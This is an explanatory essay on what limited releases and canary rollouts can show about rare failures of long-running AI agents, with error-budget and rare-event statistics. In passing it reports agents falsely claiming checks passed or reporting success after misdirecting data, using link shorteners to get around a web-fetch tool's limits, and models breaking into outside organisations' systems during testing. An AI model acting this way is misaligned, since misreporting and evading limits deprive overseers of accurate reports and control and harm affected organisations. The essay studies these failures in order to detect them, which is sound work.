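# How much a limited deployment reveals about rare failures of long-running AI agents

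## Long-running agents and what a limited release is asked to show

A limited deployment is real use of a system by a restricted group, for a restricted time or purpose, before its developer releases it more widely. Software companies have long given new versions to a small share of users, watched for trouble, and widened or withdrawn the release according to what they saw. This is called a canary release when engineers compare that small share with users who still have the old version. The users, machines or runs that receive the new version are called the cohort.

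Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, now also use limited releases. In a 2026 risk document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic described heavy use by its own staff and a "limited-release research preview" for certain customers, with no general access. The purpose is the same as with ordinary software, but an agent may work alone for hours, and the failures that matter most may occur only once in many thousands of tasks. Developers then have to use a few hundred or a few thousand runs to predict what will happen in a much larger number of future runs.

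### What happens in a run

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, uses a workable one: an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The system is built around a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. A program called the harness gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions it requests and manages its memory. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test environment for agents that operate over simulated weeks, represents an agent as a pair (H, M) of harness and model. The two together determine the next action, so a change to either can change what the agent does.

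Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The harness passes the request to the model, which returns a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far, and calls the model again. The model then returns a call to make an edit, then one to rerun the test, and so on until it returns a final answer instead of a tool call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 coding sessions by 43 developers and counted each pass through this loop as one step, made up of one model call and any tool calls that result from it. The average request took 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes.

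A run, which researchers also call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps one agent takes on one task. What can go wrong in a run depends on the agent's permissions and environment as well as the model. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default waits for the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. The environment is whatever the agent's tools can reach, which may include files, servers, websites and other people's inboxes.

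A run's situation consists of its task, tools, permissions and environment, and an agent that behaves well in one situation may behave badly in another. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) states that when organisations keep agents in service for a long time, the agents' behaviour depends on a changing mix of models, tools, data sources, permissions and prompts. A company can therefore alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model, for instance by connecting one more database.

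Some agents have no obvious end point. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes one kind that spends most of its time asleep. An event such as a timer or an incoming message wakes the agent. It then works, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Each waking period counts as a run, but the information saved in one run is available in the next.

### How long runs last

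Most agent runs are short. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure, nearly an hour, in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Whole sessions, in which user and agent go back and forth, take longer. *CacheWise* (2026) gives a median of 36 minutes for Claude Code sessions, and more than 2.6 hours in the tail.

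OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of Claude agents, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The 11 days are the length of the whole project, not of any single run.

If one ordinary turn in a thousand lasts about an hour, a cohort of 1,000 turns contains roughly one of that length. A developer with a small cohort can therefore observe a lot of everyday use and see almost no long unattended work.

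An agent's running time is different from the better-known time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR publishes for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines time horizons by how long a task takes a human expert, and the agent may need far less time, or more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also measures tasks in human time. It reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had, by May 2026, given OpenAI's Codex agent at least one task worth over eight hours of human work. That figure reflects the size of the task, but exposure to failure depends on what the agent does and for how long.

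A longer run gives an agent more occasions to take an unwanted action. It may also go wrong in ways that a short run cannot, because early mistakes lead to later ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the preview of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose persona drifted over long conversations until it sometimes became argumentative or hostile. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs.

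### Failures and failure kinds

For a release decision, a failure is an outcome that the developer or the people affected would not accept. An agent can fail without any error appearing in a log, for example by sending a customer list to the wrong address and then reporting success. A mistyped command does not count as a failure if the agent reads the error message and tries again.

The same mistake can also do more harm in some settings than in others. For its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls on a scale where 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong and 10 meant possible substantial harm. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Only 0.8% of individual actions appeared irreversible, but a run contains many actions. Irreversible actions surely cluster in certain tasks, but if they were spread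 evenly and independently across all tool calls, a run of 100 calls would include at least one 55% of the time.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss a failure. OpenAI warns that each step of a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Reviewers should therefore judge the whole run and its outcome.

A failure kind is a class of failures with the same cause. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts individual cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. These categories group cases by behaviour, which an investigator sees first. Grouping them by cause might give different categories. For example, one agent may wrongly submit a form because it mistakes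 the real site for a test site, and another because it has lost track of an instruction. These two failures are of different kinds, and fixing the cause of one leaves the other in place.

The meaning of a failure count depends on how many kinds of failure it includes. Ten failures of the same kind need one repair, while ten failures of different kinds need ten repairs and suggest that there are more kinds that have not yet appeared in the cohort.

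### Three questions for one cohort

Developers want a limited deployment to show how often a known failure happens in real use, whether there are kinds of failure nobody has seen, and whether the harm stays small while they find out.

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a new coding agent to 50 engineers, who start 1,000 runs in two weeks. The company expects 200,000 runs a month after full release. It knows from earlier tests that the agent sometimes reports a check as passed without having run it. If the true rate is 1 run in 25, the 1,000 runs should include about 40 with this failure, and chance alone will rarely move that number below 28 or above 52. The company can therefore estimate the rate to within about a third of its true value, which is precise enough to decide whether to release the agent.

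Suppose the agent also has a flaw that nobody suspects. In 1 run in 10,000, a disk fills up and the agent deletes old backups to make room. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 runs shows this flaw is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%. Nine times in ten, the company sees nothing, releases the agent, and loses backups about 20 times in the first month. If there were 20 unrelated flaws of the same rarity, the cohort would reveal about two of them on average.

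Sometimes a limited release is better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at measuring how often it happens. If the backup flaw shows up once in 1,000 runs, that proves it exists, but the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180. Proof that a failure exists can still be enough to act on. In 2026, OpenAI paused a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its evaluations had missed.

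A small cohort limits how many runs can go wrong, but not how much harm one run can do. The risk from 1,000 runs is small if the worst failure wastes an engineer's afternoon, but it may not be if a single run can wipe backups that the whole company shares. Harm can also reach systems outside the test. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, and three models got into the systems of three organisations.

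These questions also conflict, because a larger cohort gives a better estimate of known failures and a better chance of finding unknown ones, but exposes more people to both. A developer can limit harm by restricting permissions, for example by not letting the agent delete files, but a clean result is then evidence about the agent under those restrictions. The backup flaw cannot appear in a cohort where the agent can't delete files, so it will first appear after release, when users grant that permission.

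### The simplest estimate and what it assumes

If x of the n runs in a cohort fail, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is x/n, and the expected number of failures in N later runs is N × x/n. With 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the company above would expect 8,000 failures in its first 200,000 runs. These estimates and their usual margins of error depend on four assumptions, all of which are less likely to hold when runs last for hours.

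1. Each run in the cohort is a draw from the population of later runs. Early users of long runs are unusual people: Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work running in an average day, several agents at a time, far more than outside customers, and they call use inside the company "not representative".

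2. The draws are independent, so that one run's failure makes another's no more likely. Long runs overlap and share surroundings, since more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, and always-on agents carry saved information from one run into the next.

3. Each run has the same chance of failure. The median session that Zhu and colleagues recorded contained 25 tool calls and the 99th-percentile session 1,438, which gives the longest ones more than fifty times as many occasions to go wrong.

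4. Somebody notices every failure. Even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculated, so a failure deep inside a long run can easily go unread.

Departures from these assumptions affect the estimate in different ways. Failures that nobody notices always make it too low, and failures discovered late make it too low until they are found. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, for example, dated from April. If users in the limited release differ from later users, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on whether they give the agent harder tasks or watch it more closely. If runs are not independent, the estimate is still right on average but much less certain than it would be with the same number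 of independent runs. Unequal chances of failure have little effect on the estimated overall rate as long as the mix of short and long runs stays the same after release. Developers have little reason to expect the mix to stay the same, since the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length within three months.

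## How canary releases, staged rollouts and error budgets work

Most outages at a large online service start with a change that its own engineers made. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of postmortems (the reports engineers write after an outage) from 2010 to 2017, found that new versions of a program triggered 37% of outages and new configuration settings another 31%. Testing before release cannot catch every such fault, because a test environment never fully matches the live service and tests never cover everything users do. Engineers therefore try each change on a small part of the live traffic first.

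### A canary release step by step

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's 2018 workbook on running online services, describes the procedure in detail. Its example is a simple web service that returns information such as product prices. The live version works, and the new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail.

Engineers first decide how much of the service gets the new version, 5% of traffic in the example, and for how long. The canary has to handle enough requests, of enough different kinds, to represent the whole service, so a service with many functions needs more canary traffic than one whose requests are all alike. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night may miss them. A team that releases every day can't run each canary for a week unless several run at once, which Google advises against because overlapping canaries contaminate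 each other's results. For slow jobs such as video encoding, the canary must last at least as long as one job.

Next, the engineers can use a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among servers, to send the chosen 5% to servers with the new version and the rest to servers with the old one.

Engineers also have to pick metrics for the canary. Google recommends ranking the candidates by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For the web service, the best two are the share of requests that return an error code and the response time. Processor use is a worse choice because it can rise without affecting users, and engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Error codes can also cause false alarms, since a 404 ("not found") may mean that the server has lost a page or only that somebody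 shared a broken link.

Engineers then compare the canary with the control. If 5% of traffic goes to the canary and 20% of those requests fail, the error rate for the whole service is only about 1%, which can pass for ordinary noise. When the monitoring system measures the two versions separately, the error rate is 20% for the canary and almost zero for the control. The measuring window should be no longer than the canary has been running. An errors-per-hour figure read half an hour after the canary starts includes half an hour of data from before it.

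If the two error rates are similar, the release goes ahead. If the canary's is much higher, an engineer or an automatic rule pauses the release and rolls it back, which returns the affected users to the old version. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends rolling back first and looking for the cause afterwards, so that users aren't affected for as long as the investigation lasts.

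### Why the control has to run at the same time

A simpler design would replace the old version everywhere and compare metrics from before and after the change. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for instance, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend. If errors rise, they can't tell whether the new version caused the rise or whether it would have happened with the old one too. A control that runs alongside the canary covers the same period. The before-and-after design may reveal a fault sooner because all traffic goes to the new version, but it also exposes every user until engineers undo the change.

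A simultaneous control can still mislead if it differs from the canary in more than its version. For example, servers that have run for weeks can answer faster than newly started ones because their caches have filled with recent results. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley therefore recommend comparing the canary with a fresh set of servers running the old version, rather than with the main production servers. The two sets would start at the same moment, have the same number of servers and receive the same traffic. Davidovich and Chamley also suggest testing the procedure by comparing the old version with itself. If the old version fails that test, the procedure is at fault. Even with separate servers, a bad canary can affect the control by slowing down a database that both use.

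### What Google's automated analysis tests

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison between canary and control. The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A rollout tool sets up the canary and specifies for the service which machines or processes are in the canary, which are in the control, and what period to compare. The service then runs several checks, each of which takes one metric, such as the crash rate, from both groups and applies a statistical test to the two series of measurements.

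The verdict is FAIL if any check fails and PASS otherwise. A third verdict, NONE, means the service could not reach a conclusion because some of the infrastructure it relies on was down. In practice, the service needs at least five minutes of data. It returns no probability or confidence score, because its developers wanted rollout tools to act on the verdict without interpreting it.

When one failed check is enough to stop a release, each additional check increases the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident, would stop a good release 46% of the time. The service reduces this problem by learning which checks usually fail for a given program and disregarding those failures. But if a team keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal and stops flagging it.

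Davidovič and Beyer write that the service answers the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" It does not try to establish whether the canary is healthy in absolute terms, so a new version that corrupts one file in a thousand will pass if the old version does the same. Similarly, a developer who compares a new agent with its predecessor would miss a flaw that they share. Google's workbook therefore recommends checking the canary against fixed targets as well.

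Davidovič and Beyer say that relative comparisons also work very badly when a metric is normally zero. This has mattered little in Google's everyday operations, but it matters more for rare and severe failures, whose count is normally zero in both groups. A single failure in the canary is then an infinite relative increase, and if neither group has a failure, the canary passes whether the true failure rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

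### Widening the release in stages

After the canary passes, engineers usually do a staged rollout, widening the release in steps and checking the results at each one. A rule of thumb in Google's *Testing for Reliability* is to start with 0.1% of traffic and multiply by ten every 24 hours, so that the release reaches everyone on the fourth day. Each step should upgrade servers in a different part of the world, because daily traffic patterns and the mix of requests vary by region.

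The first stage is small because nobody yet knows how the release will behave. It can detect only large effects, so Google prefers the clearest signals there, such as crashes and failed requests. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and 0.1% of them normally fail. The first stage then handles 1,000 requests, of which about one should fail. If the new version fails 20% of the time, the engineers see 200 failures and can stop the rollout at once. If it doubles the normal failure rate, they see about two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. At the 10% stage, the same doubling produces about 200 failures instead of 100, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

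An agent has far fewer runs than a website has requests. The company in the earlier example expects 200,000 runs a month, or about 6,700 a day. Under the same rule, the first three stages would contain roughly 7, 67 and 670 runs, so the agent would reach every user after fewer than 750 runs.

Google also uses the growth in traffic to identify the kind of fault. When a bug affects each request independently, the rate of reports grows in proportion to traffic. The rate grows with the square of traffic if the bug needs two requests, one that damages some data and a later one that reads it. In general, the rate R is proportional to traffic raised to the power U, where U is the order of the fault. If traffic grows steadily by a factor of e (about 2.72) every K hours, the total number of reports so far is C = RK/U. Engineers can observe R and C, so they can estimate the order as U = RK/C.

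If traffic grows tenfold every 24 hours, K is 24/ln 10, or about 10.4 hours. After 12 reports, with new ones arriving at 1.15 an hour, U is about 1 and the bug is a simple one, of order one. If they are arriving at 2.3 an hour, U is about 2, and a tenfold increase in traffic will bring a hundred times as many reports. The failure rate per request then rises with the size of the release, and a rate measured at 1% of traffic would be a hundred times too low for the full release. Google has found that most bugs are of order one. Agents that read files or notes left by other agents have more opportunities for order-two bugs than a service that handles each request on its own.

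### Service-level objectives and error budgets

Engineers define how much failure is acceptable with a service-level objective (SLO), the target share of requests or time for which the service must work, because a comparison with the old version can't settle this. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring performance as the number of good events divided by the total. The error budget is the share of failure that the objective allows, or one minus the SLO. With an objective of 99.9%, a service that gets 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 failures, and an outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half of it.

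Google advises against an objective of 100% because changes are the main source of outages, so a service that must never fail could never change. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, companies judge developers largely by how fast they release new features and reliability engineers by how rarely the service fails, which gives the two groups conflicting incentives. An agreed error budget settles this conflict by letting developers release as long as some of the budget is left. When it runs out, a typical policy is to freeze all changes except urgent fixes until the service has recovered.

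The cost of a bad release follows from a short formula:

share of budget spent = e / (1 − SLO) × t / T

Here e is the share of all requests that fail, t is how long the problem lasts, and T is the budget period. The first factor, e / (1 − SLO), is the burn rate. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up its budget exactly at the end of the period. For the defective release in Google's example, an SLO of 99.9% over 30 days gives these figures:

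| | Full release | Canary on 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests that fail | 20% | 1% |
| Burn rate | 200 | 10 |
| Budget spent in one hour | about 28% | about 1.4% |
| Time until the budget is gone | 3.6 hours | 3 days |

The canary uses a twentieth as much of the error budget as a full release would, because it reaches a twentieth of the traffic. A small enough canary could run all the time. If a service has an objective of 99.9% and achieves 99.95%, a canary on 0.05% of traffic could fail completely and the service would still meet its objective.

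Error budgets also determine when an alarm goes off. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests calling an engineer when a service has spent 2% of its budget within one hour or 5% within six. The defective canary spends only 1.4% in its first hour, so an alarm for the whole service would not go off until 5% was spent, after 3.6 hours. Comparing the two versions could reveal the same fault within minutes.

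### The faults that canaries catch

Google calls its budget calculation a very simple model. The model assumes that load is uniform and that the team can spend the whole remaining budget on canaries. It covers only the unavailability that new releases cause, and excludes the impact of incidents such as a data leak. Google still considers the model a good starting point, and warns that teams trying to make it more exact often put too much work into modelling.

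These simplifications matter little when faults are frequent, quickly visible and reversible. A web request takes a few seconds at most, so even a half-hour canary includes a great many complete requests. A frequent fault will show up among them, and if it causes crashes or error codes, monitoring will detect it immediately. Rolling back then stops the harm, and most affected users only have to try again.

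*Gandalf* (2020) describes a system that monitors rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud and decides whether each may continue. During more than 18 months of use, no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage in Azure Compute, the part that runs customers' programs. About one in 13 of the system's alarms about Compute rollouts was false (92.4% precision). Most catastrophic problems appeared within an hour of the rollout, and a second, slower analysis looks for those that take longer.

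Google's *Data Integrity* reports a study of 19 data recoveries at the company, which found that the hardest cases involved small-scale corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the release that caused it. A canary that lasts a few hours would not catch such a fault.

Few estimates exist of how many incidents canaries prevent. Davidovich and Chamley reported around the start of 2019 that the navigation company Waze estimated that canaries prevented a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would have noticed. They do not explain how Waze arrived at this figure. Davidovič and Beyer believe that Google's service has "likely prevented hundreds" of outages serious enough for a postmortem, and add that groups which do not use it have noticeably more postmortems. Those groups may differ in other ways, however, and the team found the effect very hard to measure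 because nobody can observe how bad a prevented outage would have been.

More recently, CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Not all of these would necessarily have caused incidents, since the company says only that many could have caused trouble for users. Together, the figures are good evidence that canaries stop many ordinary faults, but very little evidence about rare ones, which may pass through a canary uncounted.

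### Irreversible failures and separate budgets

In its basic form, an error budget counts all failures equally. Google's *Embracing Risk* illustrates the problem with an application for managing contacts. Failing to load some profile pictures and showing a user somebody else's private contacts might produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it appropriate to shut down the entire service over the exposed contacts.

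Averages are just as misleading for stored data. An uptime objective of 99.99% is demanding, since it allows only about an hour of downtime a year. But a 2-gigabyte file with 99.99% good bytes can still contain up to 200 kilobytes of corrupted data, enough to make a program or a database unusable. *Data Integrity* concludes that uptime and data integrity need independent requirements.

Suppose the company has fixed every other fault in the coding agent that deletes backups in 1 run in 10,000, and sets an objective of 99.9% successful runs. With 200,000 runs a month, the error budget is 200 failures. The agent deletes backups about 20 times a month, which uses 10% of the budget, so under its own rule the company may keep releasing new versions. Rolling back to the old version doesn't help much either, because that doesn't restore the deleted backups.

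Google's reliability engineers have reached a similar view of error budgets, their own method. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well for "largely stateless web services", which keep little information from one request to the next. For privacy breaches and data loss, they now call for "error budgets of zero". They argue that these failures must be prevented, and that keeping them infrequent and repairing them quickly is not enough.

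A company does not have to put every failure into one budget. *Implementing SLOs* describes different objectives for different classes of request, for example 99.99% availability for paying customers and 99.9% for the rest. A company could do the same with severity, and allow its agent one failed run in a thousand but only one destroyed backup in a million. This answers the objection about counting, because twenty deletions a month would be a hundred times the permitted number, and no quantity of successful runs could make up for them.

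Separate error budgets are harder to apply to agents than to web requests, because a web service can usually classify a request when it arrives. An agent run that begins as a request to repair a test may end in a deletion. The company would have to classify the agent's actions during the run, as Anthropic did when it had Claude rate tool calls by their possible harm.

A strict budget is also difficult to check. A budget of one deletion per million runs allows 0.2 deletions a month at 200,000 runs a month, so a single deletion uses up five months' allowance. The company learns that it has exceeded the budget only when the backups are gone. *Alerting on SLOs* acknowledges that alerts also come too late for rare, valuable requests that nobody can retry. A cohort of 1,000 runs gives little warning, since it would probably include no deletions.

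Some irreversible failures can be made reversible. Google's first defence against accidental deletion is soft deletion, in which a system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a while before destroying it. If the agent's deletions worked this way, an engineer could undo most of the mistaken ones. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. In a 2021 incident that Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe, an automatic system at Google wrongly scheduled a cut to the computing resources of a critical service. The system allowed several weeks for people to intervene, but it never notified anyone that the cut was pending, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

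## The chance that a small cohort shows a given rare failure

A limit such as one destroyed backup per million runs helps only if the company can check before the full release whether its agent stays within it. How much a cohort reveals about this depends on the number of runs, n, and the chance, p, that any one run has the failure in question. The formulas below again assume that runs are independent and equally risky and that somebody notices every failure. Most departures from these assumptions make a cohort less informative, so the formulas give something close to the best case.

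### From one run to many

Suppose the company expects a million runs in five months and starts with a cohort of 1%, or 10,000 runs. The new agent emails a customer list to the wrong address in 1 of every 100,000 runs.

A single run avoids this failure with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n runs avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

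P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/100,000 and n = 10,000, the chance that the cohort shows the failure at least once is 9.5%. Over the full million runs, the company should expect ten misdirected lists, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The cohort will therefore probably miss a failure that is almost certain to happen after release.

When p is small, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−np), because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p and so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive both the exact formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, and this approximation for software that receives a steady stream of inputs. If K inputs arrive every hour, n is Kt after t hours, and the chance of a failure by then is about 1 − e^(−Ktp).

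The simpler formula depends only on the product np, the expected number of failures in the cohort. In the earlier example, the backup flaw was ten times as frequent and the cohort a tenth of the size, so np was also 0.1 and the chance of seeing the flaw was the same 9.5%.

The Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k failures as e^(−np) × (np)^k / k!. For np = 0.1, there is a 90.5% chance of no failure, 9.0% of one, and 0.5% of two or more.

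### What a clean cohort rules out

If none of the 10,000 runs fails, the usual estimate x/n is zero, which is almost certainly too optimistic. A more useful approach is to work out how high p could be before a clean cohort would be surprising. Statisticians usually set the threshold for surprise at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. The company's 10,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of about 300 misdirected customer lists per million runs. The true rate in the example, 10 per million, is one-thirtieth of the lowest rate they could rule out.

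Solving the equation without the approximation gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 299.5 per million. This is the exact Clopper–Pearson upper bound for zero failures. For any number of failures x, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer failures is 5%. With one failure in 10,000 runs the bound is about 474 per million, and with two it is about 630. Two-sided intervals, like the one given earlier for a single backup deletion, allow 2.5% at each end. For zero failures, that raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n, or 369 per million.

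The 95% means that if the true rate were above 300 per million, fewer than one cohort in twenty would show no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 300 per million, because that probability also depends on how likely high and low rates were before anyone ran the cohort. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", even though people make decisions with either.

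### Why reliable detection takes three expected failures

The same number 3 determines how large a cohort has to be to reveal a failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs e^(−np) = 0.05, which means np = 3. With one expected failure the chance is only 63%, and with two it is 86%. For the misdirected lists, the figures are:

| Runs in the cohort | Share of the million | Chance of at least one misdirected list | Upper bound if the cohort is clean |
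|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3,000 per million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 300 per million |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% | 30 per million |
| 300,000 | 30% | 95% | 10 per million |

A cohort that makes up a share f of the full release reliably reveals only failures expected to happen at least 3/f times in that release. That is 300 times for a 1% cohort and 30 times for a 10% cohort. A failure expected to happen once or twice in the million runs might not occur at all, even if the company treated the entire release as its cohort. Confirming the strict budget of one destroyed backup per million runs would take about three million clean runs, or fifteen months of full use.

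To get this information, the company has to risk the failure itself. In a cohort large enough to reveal the flaw 95% of the time, three customer lists would go astray on average if nobody intervened. Stopping at the first failure reduces the number to one, provided that somebody notices it immediately and no other run is making the same mistake at that moment. The first failure comes after 100,000 runs on average.

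Measuring the failure rate takes many more failures than detecting the flaw does. With x observed failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, provided x is above about 30. A 20% margin therefore takes 96 failures. For the misdirected lists, that would mean 9.6 million runs, and the company would have had good reason to withdraw the agent by then.

### Comparing the cohort with a control

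Some failures happen under the old version too, and the company then wants to know whether the new one makes them more frequent. Suppose the old agent falsely reports success in 1 run in 1,000 and the new one does so in 2. The power of a comparison is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. If the cohort and the control each have n runs, and the company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, the usual approximation is:

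n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk, counted in both directions, and the 0.84 from the power. For a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000, n is about 23,500 runs in each group. With only 10,000 runs in each, the company should expect about 10 failures in the control and 20 in the cohort. Chance variation in counts this small is large enough that the comparison would detect the doubling only about 45% of the time.

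For other small rates, detecting a doubling from p₁ takes about 23.5/p₁ runs in each group, compared with 3/p runs to see even one failure that occurs at rate p. If the old agent misdirected 10 customer lists per million runs and the new one misdirected 20, each group would need about 2.35 million runs, more than twice the number in the whole release.

If the company used the rest of the million runs as the control, it would know the control's failure rate almost exactly and could detect the doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000 with a somewhat smaller cohort, about 16,000 runs. But it would lose the freshly started, equal-sized control that Davidovich and Chamley recommend, and it could no longer be sure that only the version differed between the two groups.

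Another advantage of a very unequal split is that even one failure can be fairly strong evidence against the new version. Suppose a failure appears once in the 1% cohort and never in the other 99% of runs over the same period. If both versions were equally prone to it, a single failure would occur in the cohort only one time in a hundred. However, a company that watches for a hundred different failures should expect some such coincidences.

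### Predicting the next runs

Before widening a release, a company may care more about the chance that the next m runs will also be clean than about the failure rate p. It can calculate that chance with Bayesian statistics, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about p before seeing any runs. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

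Under the uniform prior, the chance of n clean runs is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean runs is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m runs are clean, given that the first n were:

P(m more clean runs) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so after 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 10,000 are all clean is about 50%. The chance is 95% for the next 526 runs and 1% for all 990,000 remaining runs.

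Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a nearly identical result for software that runs continuously. For someone with no prior knowledge, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further time t. For example, after a thousand hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of failing within the next thousand.

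The uniform prior is an odd way to represent ignorance, however. It assigns a 50% probability, before the first run, to the agent failing in more than half of all runs, and no company that believed this would release the agent. The choice of prior hardly matters for an upper bound on the failure rate. In Zhao and colleagues' driving example, the uniform prior and the classical method require the same number of failure-free miles, to within one mile. The prior matters far more for a prediction about the next 990,000 runs, because that prediction depends mostly on how much probability the prior gives to extremely low rates, and 10,000 clean runs provide almost no information about those.

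### The limits of proof by testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before anyone built AI agents. Rules for civil airliners required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this limit is not absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But under their formula, engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance that the next billion hours would also be failure-free.

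Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

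They also find that testing faster than real time could help for a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time. Running an agent in a simulated environment can also save time and avoid harming real customers, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches real use.

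Developers normally repair the flaws they find, which should make the software more reliable than its failure record suggests. Littlewood and Strigini use test data from a command and control system to show how quickly the gains diminish. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers first find and remove the faults that cause failures most often, so the remaining faults take longer and longer to find.

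A repair can also introduce a new fault, and another long period without failure may be the only way to gain confidence that it has not. So, strictly speaking, a company that changes its agent halfway through a cohort cannot combine the clean runs from before and after the change unless it has some other reason to think the change did no harm.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing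 that they were safer with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than the human rate. The hundred cars could drive that far in two months.

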